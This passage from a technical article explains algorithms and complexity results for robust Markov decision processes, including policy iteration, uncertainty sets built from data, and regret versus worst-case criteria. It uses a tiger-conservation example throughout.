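A single linear program can solve an ordinary MDP, but this does not carry over to robust MDPs. When the agent may also choose its actions, the inequalities only have to hold for at least one action in each state. The allowed values form a union of regions, one for each policy, which is generally not convex. Grand-Clément gives a linear program that avoids this by using separate variables for every deterministic policy. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has $10^{1000}$ deterministic policies, and he calls the formulation most likely impractical.

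### Exact answers and approximate ones

Value iteration can approximate the values to any accuracy, and an approximation is usually good enough to act on. Once the error is small enough, the greedy policy is optimal, and evaluating it exactly gives the exact values. But how small the error must be depends on how close the best two actions are in value, which can depend on the last digit of the data.

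In the tiger example, managing and doing nothing have the same worst case if managing costs exactly 0.45 a year. The next table uses a slightly lower cost, so managing is strictly better.

| Yearly cost of managing | Sweeps from zero until the values favour managing | Rounds of policy iteration from "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.449 | 19 | 2 |
| 0.449999 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.449999999 | 61 | 2 |

Each extra digit adds about seven sweeps but no rounds of policy iteration. The term "strongly polynomial" reflects this distinction. A polynomial algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, including all the digits of its numbers. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons depends only on how many numbers the input contains, which is set by the number of states, actions and list entries. The intermediate results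 must also stay reasonably short, because the number of operations would understate the work if each one could involve enormous numbers.

In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) justify seeking exact values partly because it is a basic theoretical question. They also point out that value iteration bounds the absolute error, while the relative error is harder to bound. An error of 0.001 is small for a loss of 5.78 but not for a loss of 0.0001. Exactness has little practical value for the conservation group. At a cost of 0.449999999, choosing the wrong policy would raise its worst-case loss by less than a hundred-millionth.

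### When the agent and nature reply in turn

Evaluation takes a lot of computation, but having the agent and nature take turns responding to each other instead can lead to a loop. In this scheme, the agent solves the ordinary MDP for one kernel, nature picks a worst kernel for the resulting policy, and the two steps repeat. The tiger example showed both this loop and how recording the worst distribution for every action breaks it.

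Other loops don't depend on unused entries or ties. Suppose an agent in state A can either stay there at a cost of 1 or gamble at no cost. If it gambles, nature either keeps it in A or sends it to state B, where every step costs 0.5 forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of B is 5.

A program can start with an estimate for A and find the best action and nature's worst replies for that estimate. It then computes the total loss if both sides keep these choices forever and uses the result as its next estimate.

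| Estimate for A | $Q$, pay | $Q$, gamble | Choices | Loss if both keep them forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | gamble, nature keeps the agent in A | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | pay | 10 |

The program alternates between 10 and 0 forever, although the robust value is 4.5. When the estimate for A is 10, staying there looks worse than moving to B. But if the agent gambles from then on, staying in A incurs no loss, and nature should send it to B. The program computes the loss without first updating nature's choice.

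Robust policy iteration can find the exact solution without iterating to the limit. Starting from "pay", it finds a loss of 10 and switches to gambling. It then evaluates gambling under the worst-case transitions for that policy, which gives a loss of 4.5. Paying for one step would now give a loss of $1+0.9\times4.5=5.05$, which is higher than 4.5, so it stops.

Ho and colleagues credit Anne Condon with showing in 1993 that several natural variants of policy iteration loop forever on some inputs. They also report that Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) questioned the convergence guarantees for two early methods that use approximate evaluation, one by Satia and Lave and one by White and Eldeib.

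### Evaluating only as precisely as necessary

Partial policy iteration, which Ho and colleagues introduced in 2021, saves time on evaluation while still accounting for the worst-case transitions for each policy. Exact evaluation is wasteful if the algorithm is about to replace the policy, so early evaluations can be rough as long as later ones become precise quickly enough.

Each round begins with a full worst-case backup, which gives a new greedy policy $\pi_k$. The program then works on nature's MDP for that policy until its values $V_k$ satisfy

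$$\|B_{\pi_k}V_k-V_k\|\le(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k.$$

This guarantees that $V_k$ is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the policy's true worst-case loss. The tolerances $\varepsilon_k$ have to shrink by a factor smaller than $\gamma$ in each round. With $\gamma=0.9$, they could be 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on.

In the example with states A and B, the first evaluation may stop once an update changes no value by more than 0.1. If the program starts from 10 and evaluates gambling by repeated updates, the value of A falls by a tenth each time, to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. After the eighth update it settles at 4.5, because moving to B has become the worse outcome. The program gets out of the loop because it lets nature change its reply during the evaluation.

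Updating the values for a fixed policy takes less computation than a full sweep. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, each update finds only one worst-case distribution per state, rather than one for every action. With 10 actions per state, ten such updates take about as much computation as one sweep. The program can also replace the repeated updates with a faster method, such as policy iteration over nature's choices of distribution.

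If $\varepsilon_{k+1}\le\gamma^c\varepsilon_k$ for some $c>1$, Ho and colleagues prove that

$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_{k+1}}\|\le\gamma^k\left(\|V^*-V^{\pi_1}\|+\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{(1-\gamma^{c-1})(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

The guaranteed rate is the same as for value iteration, and the constant can be large. With the tolerances above, the fraction is 180, although no total loss in the tiger example can exceed 10. Unlike exact policy iteration, the method may also move to a worse policy for a while. It stops when

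$$\|BV_k-V_k\|+\|B_{\pi_k}V_k-V_k\|<(1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

which ensures that the policy's worst-case loss is within $\delta$ of the optimum.

The theorem therefore does not explain why the method should be faster, and the evidence that it is comes from experiments. Ho and colleagues report that partial policy iteration outperformed robust value iteration by several orders of magnitude. They describe their complete package as many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with linear-programming solvers, but part of that gain comes from their fast methods for the inner problem. Partial policy iteration was the first policy iteration method with a convergence proof for s-rectangular sets, where the agent may have to randomise. The earlier method of Kaufman and Schaefer covers only (s,a)-rectangular sets and evaluates each policy by a fixed number of updates.

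### A game with a finite list of moves

When every transition set is a finite list, the game between the agent and nature is a turn-based stochastic game, in which two players with opposite aims control different positions and each move leads to a random next position. The agent moves at each state $s$ and incurs a loss of $L(s,a)$. Nature moves at each position $(s,a)$ by picking a distribution from the list for that position, and incurs no loss.

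The game has $|S|$ positions for the agent and $|S||A|$ for nature, which makes

$$|S|\,(1+|A|)$$

in total. With $K$ distributions on each list, the agent has $|S||A|$ moves and nature has $|S||A|K$. The model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and $K=5$ becomes a game with 11,000 positions and 60,000 moves. The tiger game has six positions and nine moves. One step of the original process takes two moves in the game, so the discount factor per move has to be $\sqrt\gamma$.

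The translation is useful because it makes results about games available. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, studied the algorithm that evaluates one player's strategy against the opponent's best reply and then improves it greedily. For a game that comes from a robust MDP, this is robust policy iteration. They proved that with $n$ positions, $m$ moves and a discount factor $\gamma$ per move, it stops after at most

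$$(m+1)\left(1+\log_{1/\gamma}\frac{n^2}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

rounds. If the discount factor is fixed, this is polynomial in the number of positions and moves, whatever the probabilities and losses are.

Hansen and colleagues' proof builds on Yinyu Ye's analysis of ordinary MDPs. Ye showed that policy iteration takes at most on the order of $\frac{mn}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$ rounds, and Hansen and colleagues removed the factor $n$ in front. Their extension of the result to games was surprising because Ye's argument relies on the linear program for an MDP, and nobody knows a comparably short linear program for these games.

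### Why the number of rounds is limited

In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) give a version of the argument that works directly with the transition sets. They show that policy iteration permanently discards at least one action every few rounds.

Give each action a penalty, the extra loss from taking it once and playing optimally afterwards:

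$$g(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

Optimal actions have a penalty of 0. For the tigers, doing nothing has a penalty of $5.96-5.78=0.18$. A policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ has a worst-case loss there of at least $Q^*(s,a)$, because it can't do better than act optimally afterwards. Its error in that state is therefore at least $g(s,a)$. Each step adds at most the policy's largest penalty to the error, before discounting, so the total error can't exceed that penalty divided by $1-\gamma$.

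Suppose the current policy's largest error is $d$. In at least one state, its action must have a penalty of at least $(1-\gamma)d$. After $t$ further rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^t d$. Once $\gamma^t<1-\gamma$, this bound is smaller than the penalty, so from then on no policy can use that action in that state.

At $\gamma=0.9$, this happens after 22 rounds. There are $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, so the model with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs at most about 220,000 rounds. The formula from the game gives roughly 25 million for the same model because it also counts nature's moves and positions. Both limits are far smaller than the number of policies, $10^{1000}$, but neither is a realistic forecast. The tiger problem took two rounds, against a limit of 88.

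The argument works for any closed transition sets, whether or not they are given as finite lists. But it bounds only the number of rounds, and each round requires an exact evaluation. When the sets are given as finite lists, nature's MDP for a fixed policy has $K$ choices in each state. Ordinary policy iteration solves this MDP in strongly polynomial time at a fixed discount factor, so the whole algorithm is strongly polynomial.

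### What if the discount factor isn't fixed?

The restriction to a fixed discount factor matters because the bounds grow quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.999999$, the 22 rounds become almost 14 million, although $\gamma$ has only six decimal places. If the discount factor is part of the input, a bound proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ can therefore be exponential in the input's length.

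Hansen and colleagues report that Oliver Friedmann constructed games on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds when the discount factor is part of the input, so the bound's dependence on the discount factor isn't just a weakness of the proof. They left open whether some other algorithm runs in polynomial time in this setting. For an ordinary MDP, linear programming does so for any discount factor.

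The question is still open. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proves that a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token forever around a graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether a certain one of the numbers visited infinitely often is even or odd. These games are important in automatic software verification. Researchers have looked for a polynomial algorithm for them for decades, but the best known algorithms are quasi-polynomial, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

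With finite lists, either answer to the question "Can the agent keep its loss at or below $x$?" at least has a short proof. The proof is an optimal policy if the answer is yes, and a kernel such as $P^*$ if it is no. Fixing either one leaves an ordinary MDP, which linear programming can solve to check the claim. The question is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, and most complexity theorists doubt that any problem in that class is NP-hard.

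(Pérez describes it as unknown whether policy iteration is polynomial for ordinary MDPs when the discount factor is part of the input. Hansen and colleagues had already described this as settled in the negative, citing Friedmann and John Fearnley.)

### Sets without a short list

The reduction to a game requires a list of nature's moves, but a transition set that isn't given as a list may have too many extreme points to enumerate. Three papers from 2026 deal with such sets. The table gives the known results for (s,a)-rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor.

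| Transition sets | Exact worst case of one policy | Exact robust values |
|---|---|---|
| finite lists | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| L∞ balls | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| L1 balls | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| Lp balls, whole number p above 1 | at least as hard as comparing sums of p-th roots | at least as hard |
| linear inequalities | polynomial | polynomial |

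An L∞ ball allows each probability to differ from its estimate by at most a fixed radius. The set in the previous section with 20 next states and 184,756 extreme points is the L∞ ball of radius 0.05 around the uniform distribution.

In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for these sets. Behzadian and coauthors had claimed in 2021 that a polynomial bound followed from the result on games, but Asadi and colleagues call this an oversight. The known reduction doesn't apply to the s-rectangular sets in that claim, and for (s,a)-rectangular sets it can produce exponentially many moves.

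The new proof uses the simple shape of nature's best reply. Nature raises some probabilities by the full radius and lowers others by the full radius, unless they reach 0 or 1 first. At most one probability changes by some other amount. Differences between nature's replies are therefore sums and differences of a small stock of numbers. The paper shows that such sums can have only a limited number of orders of magnitude. Since policy iteration keeps halving the relevant differences, it runs out of possible sizes after polynomially many rounds. (An AI mathematics agent called Aletheia, built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version of the underlying theorem, but the result doesn't depend on it.)

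In May, Asadi and colleagues extended this to L1 balls, which limit the total change nature can make. For a fixed discount factor and $n$ states, evaluating one policy takes on the order of $n^3\log^2 n$ rounds on nature's side for both L1 and L∞ balls. The January bound for L∞ balls was larger by a factor of $n$.

The same paper shows why other Lp balls are different. An L2 ball, for example, limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Suppose three next states have losses of 1, 0 and 0 and estimated probabilities of one third each. With a radius of 0.1, the upper expectation is

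$$\frac13+0.1\times\frac{\sqrt6}{3}\approx0.415.$$

A single backup can turn rational numbers into an irrational one. When several states contribute different square roots, deciding whether the total loss reaches a given threshold can require comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for that comparison, or even shown that it is in NP, although the question dates from 1976.

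To prove that the robust problem is at least this hard, the paper builds a process with three layers. The final states have fixed costs, which nature's best replies in the middle layer turn into the required roots, and the first state averages these roots. The agent has no choices, so the difficulty lies entirely in evaluating one policy exactly. Approximating its value remains easy, because value iteration works for these sets as well. The paper also limits how hard the threshold question can be by showing that it belongs to a class of problems about polynomial equations and inequalities that computers can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

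The experiments in the May paper measure how many rounds policy iteration takes for L1 and L∞ balls, using exact fractions and models with up to 256 states. On four standard types of problem, including grid navigation and inventory management, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits even for the largest models. On a chain designed to be difficult, it grew in proportion to the number of states. All the counts were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit. The main results are for a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the future matter much less than in most applications, but the paper reports similar trends for the other discount factors tested. Because the experiments count rounds, they give little information about running time compared with an approximate method.

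For sets described by linear inequalities, Pérez proved in April that an algorithm can evaluate a fixed policy exactly in polynomial time. The direct linear program would need one inequality for each of the infinitely many distributions in the set. Linear programming duality replaces these with a short list of inequalities and some extra variables. Policy iteration is then polynomial at a fixed discount factor, but it is not known to be strongly polynomial, because nobody knows a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs. Pérez takes the bound on the number of rounds directly from ordinary MDPs. The penalty argument in the May paper gives a separate proof of such a bound for these sets.

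If the discount factor is part of the input, the threshold question for these sets is in NP, since a program can guess a policy and then evaluate it. For s-rectangular sets, the optimal policy may involve irrational probabilities, so the program may not be able to guess it exactly. Pérez shows only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, which still allows exponential running time.

Pérez also uses robust policy iteration for a problem that doesn't start from uncertainty: computing a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states of an ordinary MDP behave. In the equivalent robust MDP, each state is a pair of original states, and the reward is the difference between their rewards. The agent picks the action that best exposes the differences, while nature matches up the possible next states to make the pair look as similar as possible. Linear inequalities naturally describe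 the possible matchings. In Pérez's experiments, robust policy iteration computed the metric more efficiently than the standard method, which repeats a backup until the values settle.

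## What does the guarantee promise, and what does caution cost?

If the actual next-state distribution at every step belongs to the transition set for the current state and action, a policy's expected total loss from state $s$ is at most its worst-case loss $V^\pi(s)$. For a robustly optimal policy, this bound is the robust value $V^*(s)$. The guarantee holds even if the actual distributions change from year to year and depend on the whole history.

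The ceiling applies to the average loss over possible futures, not to the loss in each one. Managing the tigers has an expected loss of 5.78, but with probability 0.06 they still die out in the first year, in which case the total loss is 9.35.

The guarantee for a policy depends only on the sets for the actions it takes. The ceiling of 5.78 on the cost of managing holds even if unmanaged tigers die out with probability 0.3, far outside the assumed range. But if managed tigers die out with probability 0.08 instead of 0.06, managing costs 6.22, which is above the ceiling.

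Small errors do limited damage. Suppose that each actual distribution differs from some member of its set by moving at most probability $m$ between next states, and let $D$ be the gap between the policy's largest and smallest worst-case losses. Each step then adds at most $\gamma mD$ to the expected loss, so the total exceeds the ceiling by at most

$$\frac{\gamma mD}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $m=0.02$ and $D=4.22$ this is 0.76, and the actual excess is 0.44. But the multiplier grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a planner with a long horizon needs sets that contain the true transition probabilities.

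### Sets from data

Statistics offers one way to get such sets. The planner counts transitions, estimates each distribution and surrounds it with a confidence region, a set that a procedure constructs so that it contains the truth with a chosen probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a state and action with $n$ observed transitions, the region is an L1 ball around the observed frequencies with radius

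$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

Each region excludes the true distribution with probability at most $\delta/(|S||A|)$. The probability that at least one region does so is at most the sum of these bounds, which is $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true kernel lies in the product of the regions, and the ceiling holds for every policy at once.

With $\delta=0.05$, the 95 per cent probability describes the procedure. If many groups collected their own data and followed the procedure, at least 95 per cent of them on average would get valid ceilings. A Bayesian planner can instead build a credible region that contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability given the data. The group can then say how probable it is that its own model lies in the region, but that probability depends on the prior.

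The Hoeffding region needs a lot of data to become narrow. Suppose the conservation group has records of unmanaged populations covering 100 population-years, summed across all sites, with 14 extinctions. For the tiger model's two states and two actions, the radius at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.34, so the extinction probability may differ from 0.14 by up to 0.17 in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 0.06, for a range of 0.08 to 0.20, takes about 800 population-years.

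Using the exact binomial distribution gives a narrower interval. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe the usual construction, which puts a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, around each transition probability and divides $\delta$ among them. Here only one probability is unknown, so its interval can use all of $\delta$, or 5 per cent. For 14 extinctions in 100 population-years, the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.22. The Hoeffding margin would still be 0.15 even if it didn't have to share $\delta$ among four state-action pairs. A state-action pair without any data gets the interval from 0 to 1.

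The factor $2^{|S|}$ is the main obstacle in larger models. It comes from bounding the error for every group of next states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a radius of 0.1 requires about 141,000 transitions for each state-action pair, or 1.4 billion in total. If the planner knows in advance how the states rank from best to worst, the worst case only moves probability towards lower-ranked states, so about 1,000 groups matter instead of $2^{1000}$. Petrik and Russell show that the factor then falls to $|S|$, which reduces the requirement to about 3,800 transitions per pair.

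### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

A confidence region protects against more than the planner needs. It makes the worst-case expected value high enough for every possible value function, but the proof of the ceiling only uses one. Petrik and Russell show that it is enough if, in every state,

$$\max_{p\in T(s,\pi(s))}\sum_{s'}p(s')V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p_{\text{true}}(s')V^\pi(s').$$

The true distribution may lie outside the set, as long as the set contains something at least as bad for this policy.

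Suppose the group's posterior for the tigers' extinction probability without management is roughly normal, with mean 0.14 and standard deviation 0.03. A symmetric 95 per cent region runs from about 0.08 to 0.2, but only the upper end affects the backup. Since 95 per cent of the posterior lies below 0.189, the group can use 0.189 as the worst case instead of 0.2 with the same confidence. This lowers the ceiling for doing nothing from 6.43 to 6.30.

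With more states, the bad direction depends on the values, and the values depend on the sets. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, deals with this circle by going around it:

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, and each value function on the list, use samples from the posterior to find an expected next-state loss that the true one exceeds with probability at most $\delta/(|S||A|)$.
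3. Build the smallest L1 ball that reaches all of these losses. Its centre need not be the estimated distribution.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. If they are also large enough for the resulting values, stop. Otherwise add those values to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never end, in which case the program can fall back on credible regions wherever the test still fails.

Petrik and Russell measured how cautious each method is by counting how often its bound was wrong. A method designed for 95 per cent confidence should fail about 5 per cent of the time, and a much lower rate means that its sets are larger than necessary. In a single backup with five next states, the Hoeffding and credible regions never failed in 200 simulated datasets, while RSVF failed in about 5 per cent of them. If the other two had a true failure rate of 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures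 in 200 datasets would be about 1 in 30,000. The test favoured the Bayesian methods, because the true distributions were drawn from the prior they used.

On complete MDPs, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the other methods but also never failed, so even its sets were larger than necessary. One likely reason is that the planner assumes the worst case in every state at once, although the estimates are unlikely to be too optimistic in every state. Using the estimated probabilities without any set gave the most accurate predictions but no useful protection against overestimating the result.

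Schnitzer and colleagues shrink the sets in another way, by using known links between transitions. Ignoring such links can overstate the risk, as in the earlier example where the same probability appeared in two places. Suppose a Mars rover communicates over two channels with unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. At one position, the chance of success is $\theta_1$, which is estimated from data to be between 0.8 and 0.9. At another, it is the average of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which is estimated to be between 0.6 and 0.7. Then $\theta_2$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. At a third position that relies only on the second channel, the planner can use this interval even if the rover has never been there, whereas separate intervals for each position would leave the range at 0 to 1.

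The resulting set of kernels isn't rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it until it is. The guarantee still holds because the enlarged set contains the original. One version first computes the tightest interval for each distinct transition probability, and each sweep then takes the same amount of computation as with ordinary intervals. On six families of benchmarks, with up to 1.7 million states, they report substantially tighter estimates than the usual intervals give.

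All of this depends on having the correct links. If they are wrong, the constraints may contradict each other. Such a contradiction is some warning, because it happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the links are correct. But wrong links can also fit the data by chance, and the ceiling may then be invalid.

### Sets from merging states

Transition sets can also come from a large MDP with known probabilities. The infra-Bayesian construction, called coarsening, merges groups of its states to get a smaller model. For each merged state and action, the planner takes each original state in the group and adds up its probabilities of moving into each merged state. This gives one distribution for each original state, and together these distributions form the transition set.

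Suppose that the full tiger model distinguishes connected from fragmented populations. Its transition probabilities are:

| Current state | Action | To connected | To fragmented | To extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| connected | do nothing | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| fragmented | do nothing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| connected | manage | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| fragmented | manage | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

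Merging the first two states into "extant" means adding the third and fourth columns. For doing nothing, this leaves two distributions, with extinction probabilities of 0.08 and 0.2. For managing, both rows give 0.06. The result is exactly the two-state example, and the guarantee carries over: managing costs at most 5.78 from either kind of population. (If the merged states had different losses, the planner would have to use the largest.)

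The merged process usually isn't Markov, because last year's events are evidence about whether the population is connected. This doesn't affect the ceiling, since nature's choices may depend on the whole history. In the full model, each year's extinction probability for unmanaged tigers is either 0.08 or 0.2. For an observer who can't tell the two kinds of population apart, the probability is a weighted average of these values, and the credal set contains all such averages.

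Merging makes the planner more cautious because the backup allows the population to be fragmented every year. Doing nothing has a worst case of 6.43 in the merged model, but in the full model it costs 5.40 from a connected population and 6.18 from a fragmented one. Merging also prevents the planner from choosing actions based on connectivity. A group that can observe connectivity should leave connected populations alone and manage fragmented ones, which costs 4.82 and 5.22 respectively.

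Merging states saves computation. If a million states are merged into 1,000 groups of 1,000, each group has a list of 1,000 distributions. If every action can lead to every state, a sweep of the merged model takes a thousandth as many multiplications as a sweep of the full model. But building the lists requires one pass through the full model, and groups whose members behave very differently produce ceilings too high to be useful.

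### The price of caution

Suppose the probability of extinction without management is fixed but unknown. The table lists the earlier losses and each policy's regret, which here means its loss minus the smaller of the two policies' losses at the same probability.

| Unmanaged extinction probability | Loss, doing nothing | Loss, managing | Regret, doing nothing | Regret, managing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
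| 0.08 | 4.19 | 5.78 | 0 | 1.59 |
| 0.14 | 5.58 | 5.78 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 6.43 | 5.78 | 0.65 | 0 |

A robust planner chooses to manage. If neglect would have been fairly safe, managing loses 1.59 more than doing nothing, an increase of 38 per cent. In the worst case, managing loses 0.65 less. A planner who minimises the largest regret would do nothing, since the largest regret is then 0.65 instead of 1.59. Choosing a best-effort policy doesn't remove the extra loss from managing, because the choice is only among policies with the same worst case.

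A group that minimises regret could lower its worst-case expected regret further by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, to choose its policy. If it manages with probability 0.29 and otherwise does nothing, its expected regret is at most about 0.46 for any value of the unknown probability in the range. Randomising never helps under the robust criterion when each action has its own credal set. It helps here because regret compares both policies under the same unknown probability, and no single value of that probability gives both policies high regret.

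A Bayesian who considers only the two ends of the range and these two policies would manage if they put more than 71 per cent of the weight on 0.2. The earlier threshold of about 60 per cent was for a probability redrawn every year. Someone who thinks the two ends are about equally likely, but uses the robust criterion out of habit, gives up more for protection than they think it is worth.

### Worst loss or largest regret?

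The robust value is useful because the size of a loss can matter even if no other policy would have done much better, as when a group runs out of money. If the group can't afford an expected loss above 6, managing is sure to stay within that limit, but doing nothing might not. The robust ceiling on expected loss also holds if the extinction probability changes every year, whereas the regrets in the table assume that it stays fixed.

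The robust criterion ignores how much the agent gives up, which is the argument for using regret instead. Under the robust criterion, the agent would manage even if doing nothing led to almost no loss at 0.08. The choice also depends only on whether the upper limit of the range is above or below 0.152, so a slightly different confidence level could reverse it.

Regret also has a weakness, because the choice between two policies can depend on a third that the group rejects. Suppose the only possible probabilities are 0.08 and 0.2, and the group learns of an emergency programme that would cost 8 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The largest regret of doing nothing rises to 1.93, while that of managing stays at 1.59. The new programme's largest regret is 3.81, so the group rejects it but still switches from doing nothing to managing. The robust ranking of the two original policies stays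 the same.

Regret is also harder to compute by backups. It subtracts the loss of the best policy for a complete kernel, so nature's choices in different states can't be separated in the usual way. For a decision like the tigers', with few policies and one unknown number, it makes sense to calculate both criteria and compare the results in a table. If the group has no hard limit on its losses and believes the probability is stable, a possible saving of 0.65 seems a weak reason to risk 1.59.

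### A measured price

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in simulations. Their agents repeatedly choose between two options, one with a 70 per cent chance of a reward of 1 and the other with a 30 per cent chance, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better option also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and guards against both cases. The Bayesian agents in the table do assign one and take the option with the highest expected reward.

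| Actual share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.60 | 9.60 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.40 | 39.60 |

Caution helps a great deal when the prior is badly wrong, makes no difference when a correct prior already leads to the cautious choice, and causes a large loss when the world is almost certainly safe. The last figure equals the expected loss from taking the worse option 99 times. The result in the middle row depends on an extreme error, a prior of 1 per cent for something that is true 99 per cent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how often caution would help in practice.

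In another of their experiments, one option succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The cautious agent takes the second, which guarantees at least 0.4. This choice also minimises the largest possible regret, which is 0.3 per choice for the second option and 0.5 for the first. The worst-case and regret criteria agree here because the second option has both the better worst case and the better best case. They can disagree in the tiger problem, where managing has the better worst case but doing nothing has the better best case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also take the second option.

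The implementation covers only stateless problems, in which a choice never affects the situation the agent faces next, so it doesn't test multi-step backups. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

### Learning the sets while acting

So far the planner has known its credal sets before acting. An agent may instead have to learn them from experience while nature keeps choosing distributions from them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies this problem for tasks with many episodes of $H$ steps each. The paper contrasts it with most earlier work on learning in robust MDPs, where the credal set is a ball of a known kind and the agent trains in a simulator that uses the distributions at its centre, facing the rest of the set only later.

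Regret is defined differently here, by comparing the agent's total reward with what it could have guaranteed per episode if it had known the transition sets from the start. Comparing the reward with that of the best policy in hindsight would be too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a result by Tian and coauthors that, for some robust MDPs, regret measured against that policy grows exponentially with episode length.

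Tian and coauthors also gave an efficient learning algorithm. The table compares its regret after $N$ episodes with the newer bound. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

| Who | Regret after $N$ episodes | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and coauthors | $\tilde O\big(H^2(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert N^2)^{1/3}\big)$ | yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | $\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert N}\big)$ | no |

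Under both bounds, the average regret per episode goes to 0. Halving it takes eight times as many episodes under the older bound and four times as many under the newer one. But the newer bound grows faster with the number of states. Ignoring the hidden factors, the newer bound is lower only when $N$ exceeds $|S|^7|A|/H^6$. With 10 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 100 episodes for 10 states and a billion for 100 states.

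Learning can reduce how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious, because several descriptions of the same world may be true at once. If unmanaged tigers always die out with probability 0.08, the ranges 0.08 to 0.1 and 0.08 to 0.2 are both true. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret for every candidate description receives, on average, at least about as much reward as the most favourable true description guarantees. In the tiger example, the narrower range would lower the ceiling for doing nothing from 6.43 to 4.74.

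The conservation group can't use these results directly, though, because they assume that every episode starts afresh, and extinction is permanent. The results would apply to an agency that looks after many similar populations one after another, but not to a group with a single population that it could lose while learning.

Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that is proportional to $\sqrt N$ and grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. Appel and Kosoy mention an algorithm that does this for two-player games, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves. In a robust MDP, those moves are probability distributions, which the agent doesn't see. For example, the group sees whether the tigers survived the year, but not whether their chance of dying out was 0.08 or 0.2.
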